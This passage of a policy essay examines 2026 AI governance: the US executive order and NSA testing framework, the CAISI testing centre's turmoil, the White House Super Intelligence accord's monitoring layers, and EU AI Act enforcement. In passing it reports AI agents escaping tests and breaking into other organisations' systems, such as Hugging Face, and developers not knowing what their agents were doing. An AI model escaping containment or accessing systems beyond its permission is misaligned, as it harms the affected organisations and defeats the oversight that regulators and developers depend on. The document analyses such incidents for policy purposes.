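Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. Pompilio (2026) pointed out in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that it was nearly identical to the draft Politico had published on 22 May. The main change was to cut the 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President JD Vance's lawyer, thought Sacks had only delayed what was practically the same document.

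*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and related tasks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed it, after consulting other officials.

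Suppose a company is developing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It can ask the government whether the model is above the threshold. If it is, the company can let officials use the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its secrets. The company and the government then choose trusted partners, such as a bank or an electricity company, to get the model early so they can repair their own systems before attackers have anything similar.

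The company can decline at any point. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered officials two days would still comply with the framework.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, the field in which the NSA has the most expertise. It does not direct officials to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This fits the weak form of the capacity claim, that what governments can test shapes what they ask for. But Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed officials, so they had reason to start with cyber capabilities anyway.

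The administration soon showed that it could compel companies. Within three days of Claude Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing export restrictions, which led the company to withdraw the model in June, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). Trump had issued an order disclaiming any licensing of new models ten days before the letter. The restrictions were crude because they applied to foreign users and not to the model's safety, but they did not require Anthropic's consent.

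### A confidential framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 4 August they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. The framework was not public, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had given no sign of when it would publish it. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say that one had taken place.

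The NSA wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director would not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since attackers could learn from them. That reason does not apply to the terms of the arrangement, such as which kinds of results would worry officials or how long they expect to have a model. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law.

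Mingyan Liu raised another objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that the NSA has no outsider to catch its mistakes because it both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. She also criticised the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get a valuable head start. She proposed bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on the developers' money. She acknowledged that this would take extra time. Her proposal also suggests that the government had more technical help available than it was using.

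### The testing centre in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in about three months. The administration hired Collin Burns in April and removed him within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In June, Fall took part in the talks with Anthropic about restoring access to its models, and he resigned in July.

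A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That may be true, but the centre still had no permanent director in November. Arvind Raman, who heads its parent agency, NIST, was running it as well.

Burns's removal is the clearest case of the government reducing its own technical capacity. Few experienced testers work outside the AI companies, so an administration that rejects the companies' former employees has few candidates left. A director who had just left Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest when testing its models, but he could have recused himself from those tests.

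The centre also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The classified framework and the lack of a director might partly explain why the centre stopped publishing, but neither explains why it could not publish tests of models already on sale, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025.

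On 29 September Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

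Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI influence and money. Britain's experience partly supports the second group, since its institute has worked close to the prime minister from the start and still publishes unflattering results. But the British institute had a secure budget and stable leadership, which CAISSI lacked.

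### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the July 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

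Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure they do not hack into systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems

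The third layer is the most promising because the auditor would examine how a company controls its models, not just how a finished model answers questions. But the accord sets no standard for the audit. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord also has no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers gives the government a copy of the report, so a company could receive a damning audit in private and still keep its promise.

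Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. One of his three deputies is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating some of the same companies. Sacks, who had helped stop the May order, is an outside participant, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relayed press reports of the group's charter. The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and of overregulating it. It may also consider a law requiring developers to tell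 the government about security breaches and ways around their safeguards.

On 3 December Clayton's group met the signatories and agreed some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
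| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, companies must hire their auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors will presumably apply. The companies also had not fully defined the "critical areas" their controls would monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of a Semafor report.

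### The 2023 and 2026 texts compared

| | July 2023 commitments | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | The company and outside experts it chooses | The government, if the company agrees | The company |
| Subjects | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias and others | Hacking and related abilities | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended access |
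| Who checks the company | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor and a board committee |
| What the public learns | A report on each major new model | Nothing the government or company must disclose | Nothing in the four layers |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The June order gave the government early access to models, which the 2023 text had not provided. The accord added outside checks on a company's own controls. Neither document repeats the 2023 promise to publish safety results, which is a loss for the public. Companies may still publish them, and the 2023 promises were meant to last until regulation replaced them. But when FedScoop asked the 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep those promises, only some explicitly said yes, according to its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

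### Reasons, critics and defenders

The administration was open about preferring voluntary arrangements. The June order says that America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them when the accord was signed, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) reported that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high". *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

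In 2023 Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said that the government needed more experts, but Trump's officials do not seem to have given a shortage of experts as a reason for keeping the arrangements voluntary. One of the companies, OpenAI, even argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, that the federal government had capabilities no private company could replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in weapons. OpenAI had a reason to flatter the federal government because it wanted federal rules, but officials do have access to secrets that companies lack.

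Critics attacked the June order from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction and feared that officials would use the order to control other aspects of AI. The letter to Anthropic ten days later lends his worry some support, since a company that has just seen the government take a rival's model off the market may not feel free to refuse a request. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that the Super Intelligence Force was no replacement for legislation.

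BGR called the order "a workable starting point". Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that AI would work as its developers intended. Mondaq made a better case for it, arguing that developers know things about their technology that regulators may not, and that detailed government rules could soon be out of date. This version of the capacity argument is a good reason to use outside auditors, but not to make them optional. American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, even though the government does not employ all the accountants.

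### More capacity, fewer obligations

Section 3 of the June order is the best evidence that a lack of technical capacity did not cause Washington to choose voluntary arrangements. It directs officials to build the tests and set the threshold that a binding rule would need, but states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. That limit does not depend on how good the tests become. If officials had been waiting until they could measure the danger, they would have left the question of mandatory licensing open.

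A defender of the strong form of the capacity claim could answer that the government was not ready in 2026 either. CAISI was small and badly led, and the NSA was only starting to build its benchmarks. But political decisions caused several of these weaknesses. The White House removed a director because of his former employer and, after industry lobbying, cut the maximum time testers could spend with a model by two-thirds. Congress kept CAISI's budget at $10 million.

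Doubts about legal authority explain part of the choice, since Ball and others doubted that the president could require review before release without a new law. They do not explain why the administration avoided lighter requirements. In October 2023, when the government had far fewer testers, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their test results. Trump revoked that requirement and did not replace it. American developers therefore had fewer federal obligations in 2026 than in late 2023, although the government could test more.

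The events of 2026 show that technical capacity does not lead to binding rules by itself, but they are better evidence about Trump's administration than about Biden's. A White House that wanted binding rules might have used the same testers differently, so the events of 2026 cannot show what Biden would have done with them in July 2023.

### Proposals after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 250 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, proposed that Congress put proper funding for CAISSI into bills the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as those that keep the government open. He thought a separate AI bill might get the 60 votes it would normally need in the Senate, but that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives,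 so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

More money for CAISSI would be easier to secure than new legal powers. Its budget is tiny by federal standards, OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it, and a House committee with a Republican majority had already backed doubling it. More money would let CAISSI hire testers and repeat its tests, but developers would still not have to hand over their models. Wiblin expects CAISSI to become the home of American AI regulation, which would require Congress to give it legal powers that NIST has never had over AI companies.

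## Do laws that compel disclosure and access end the dependence?

Even when a law lets a regulator test a model without the developer's consent, the regulator still needs people who know how to test it. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to order a company to give its testers access to a general-purpose model, which neither Britain's institute nor its American counterpart can do. By early December, as far as the public record shows, the Commission had used its new powers over these models only to send written questions.

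### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Four articles of the Act set out its enforcement powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
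|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | The documents must be insufficient to judge compliance, or there must be a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern |
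| 101 | Fine a company | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For any company with a turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent is more than €15 million, so it sets the maximum fine. A developer with sales of €40 billion a year would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists ignoring a request for documents and refusing access to a model among the grounds for a fine, so a company cannot escape a penalty by withholding evidence.

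In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defined access to include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. The Commission sets the deadline for this white-box access, whereas British testers have to take whatever time and access a developer offers.

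The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens a formal case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law.

Under Article 93 of the Act, a company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. The White House had no such powers over the commitments companies made in July 2023.

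Developers that had already put a model on the market when the duties began have more time to comply, until August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Questions to the developers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which seems to be when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests.

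Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered developers' security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. The second set required no testers, because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary.

In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Legal power made a difference here because the Office could threaten a fine, while an official relying on a voluntary commitment could only have asked again.

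Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had replied to the August requests by 9 November and that the Office was still analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Three days earlier, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many times their AI agents had escaped from tests, which models were involved, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since.

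The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

On 1 December Virkkunen said the Commission would make full use of its enforcement powers, according to Infostart's *Megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta the next day about apps that generate fake nude images, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission had not announced an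 evaluation under Article 92, formal proceedings or a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

The lack of an evaluation so far is weak evidence that the Office could not run one. Four months is a short time, and under the Act the Commission should generally read documents before it tests a model for compliance. Virkkunen told the journalists that requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Politics may also slow enforcement. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

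### Who would do the testing

The AI Office's staffing is better evidence. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission had planned for about 140 when it set up the Office in 2024 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*), so the Office reached its target just as enforcement began. Most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Britain's institute, which does not enforce rules, has over a hundred technical staff.

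The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but the request depends on the EU's 2027 budget. It has also advertised 40 contract posts in two of the Office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It is unclear whether the two figures overlap. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models because it has only about 35 people working on enforcement.

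The Office has been slow to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, held the adviser's job by the time enforcement began. The Office did attract some experienced people, including one from Google and one from Britain's institute.

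The Commission can also draw on outside expertise. In June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the Office a formal warning about a model, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate it. In 2025 the Office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided among risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. That is a useful sum for designing tests, but Britain's institute spends more than six times as much every year.

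Anyone the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must be independent of the developers. Under the July regulation, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, but these ties do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. The rule is sensible but may be hard to apply, because the outsiders who know most about testing frontier models have usually learned by working with the companies.

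The Office also needs somewhere to run the tests. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what developers told it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise. On 1 December Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, proposed giving the Office computing power from the EU's AI Factories, which are public computing centres, to make independent checks of safeguards possible (Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*). The EU already had far more public chips than Britain in 2023, three years before he made this proposal.

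If the Commission ordered a developer to hand over the weights of a new model, it would need a server that spies could not break into, a simulated network for the model to attack, biologists to judge the model's answers on viruses, and people to run all of this before the results went out of date. Britain took more than two years to build such an operation. Until the Commission has one, its best evidence about a dangerous ability will be the developer's own tests, or tests by an evaluator the developer chose. The August requests reflected this by including questions about how companies had used outside experts.

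A shortage of evaluators also weakens the Commission's legal power. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so it cannot use this power unless it can evaluate models or find someone who can.

### Models that nobody has released

The Act may not reach the models that worry officials most. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap, because legislators had finished products in mind. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt.

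The Commission evidently reads its powers more broadly. Virkkunen said on 1 December that a company may not continue developing a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and the July regulation would be of little use in an emergency if the Commission could never act before a release. The companies have not publicly challenged this reading in court.

If the narrow reading is right, the Commission can demand access to a model only once Europeans can use it, whereas Britain's institute often gets access earlier, with the developer's agreement. A company could also keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic apparently did with Mythos 5.1. Under the narrow reading, the Commission probably could not have demanded access to that model, however many testers it employed.

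### California, New York and Illinois

American states have moved from promises to law without giving themselves access to models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked reporting rule. The count includes further training after the original run, as Huxiu notes. The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. They must:

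- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report when they release a new model, with a summary of their risk assessments
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

The reports on incidents and internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which makes the central promise of the Seoul summit a legal duty. But each company still writes its own framework, so it can avoid violations by promising little.

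New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. As far as the public record shows, neither state has a team that can test a frontier model, and neither law gives officials a right to examine one.

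Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. According to Huxiu, its SB 315 requires yearly audits by independent third parties from 2028 and regulates the development of models as well as their release. Huxiu also reports that the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, so oversight of training depends on the audits and the assessments of internal use. An audit law lets a state with no evaluators have developers checked at their own expense. But the state still needs someone to judge whether an audit was any good, and the auditor depends on the developer for repeat business.

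### Disclosure without testers

Defenders of these laws can reasonably reply that regulators need few experts to get value from disclosure. Rivals, journalists and academics also read published frameworks, and four university researchers scored all 16 White House signatories using only public documents. A lawyer can compare what a company reported with what newspapers found, which is roughly how the Commission arrived at its November questions. The threat of a penalty for false statements also makes companies check their facts before publishing. And a law delayed until the state had hired testers might be delayed for years, as Britain's has been.

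This argument works best for facts the company already knows, such as who can access a model's weights, which tests it ran or how many incidents it recorded. Under the July 2023 commitments, outsiders still did not know most of these facts. A state could learn them with a few lawyers and enough time, and the Commission has already obtained answers from every developer it questioned on safety.

The argument is much weaker for what the company has missed. Virkkunen has remarked that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and an honest report from such a developer would still be wrong. Chemical companies also have to report their toxic releases, but an inspector can check those reports by sampling the river downstream. The only comparable check on an unreleased model is to test the model itself, which requires both the right to access it and someone who knows how to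 test it.
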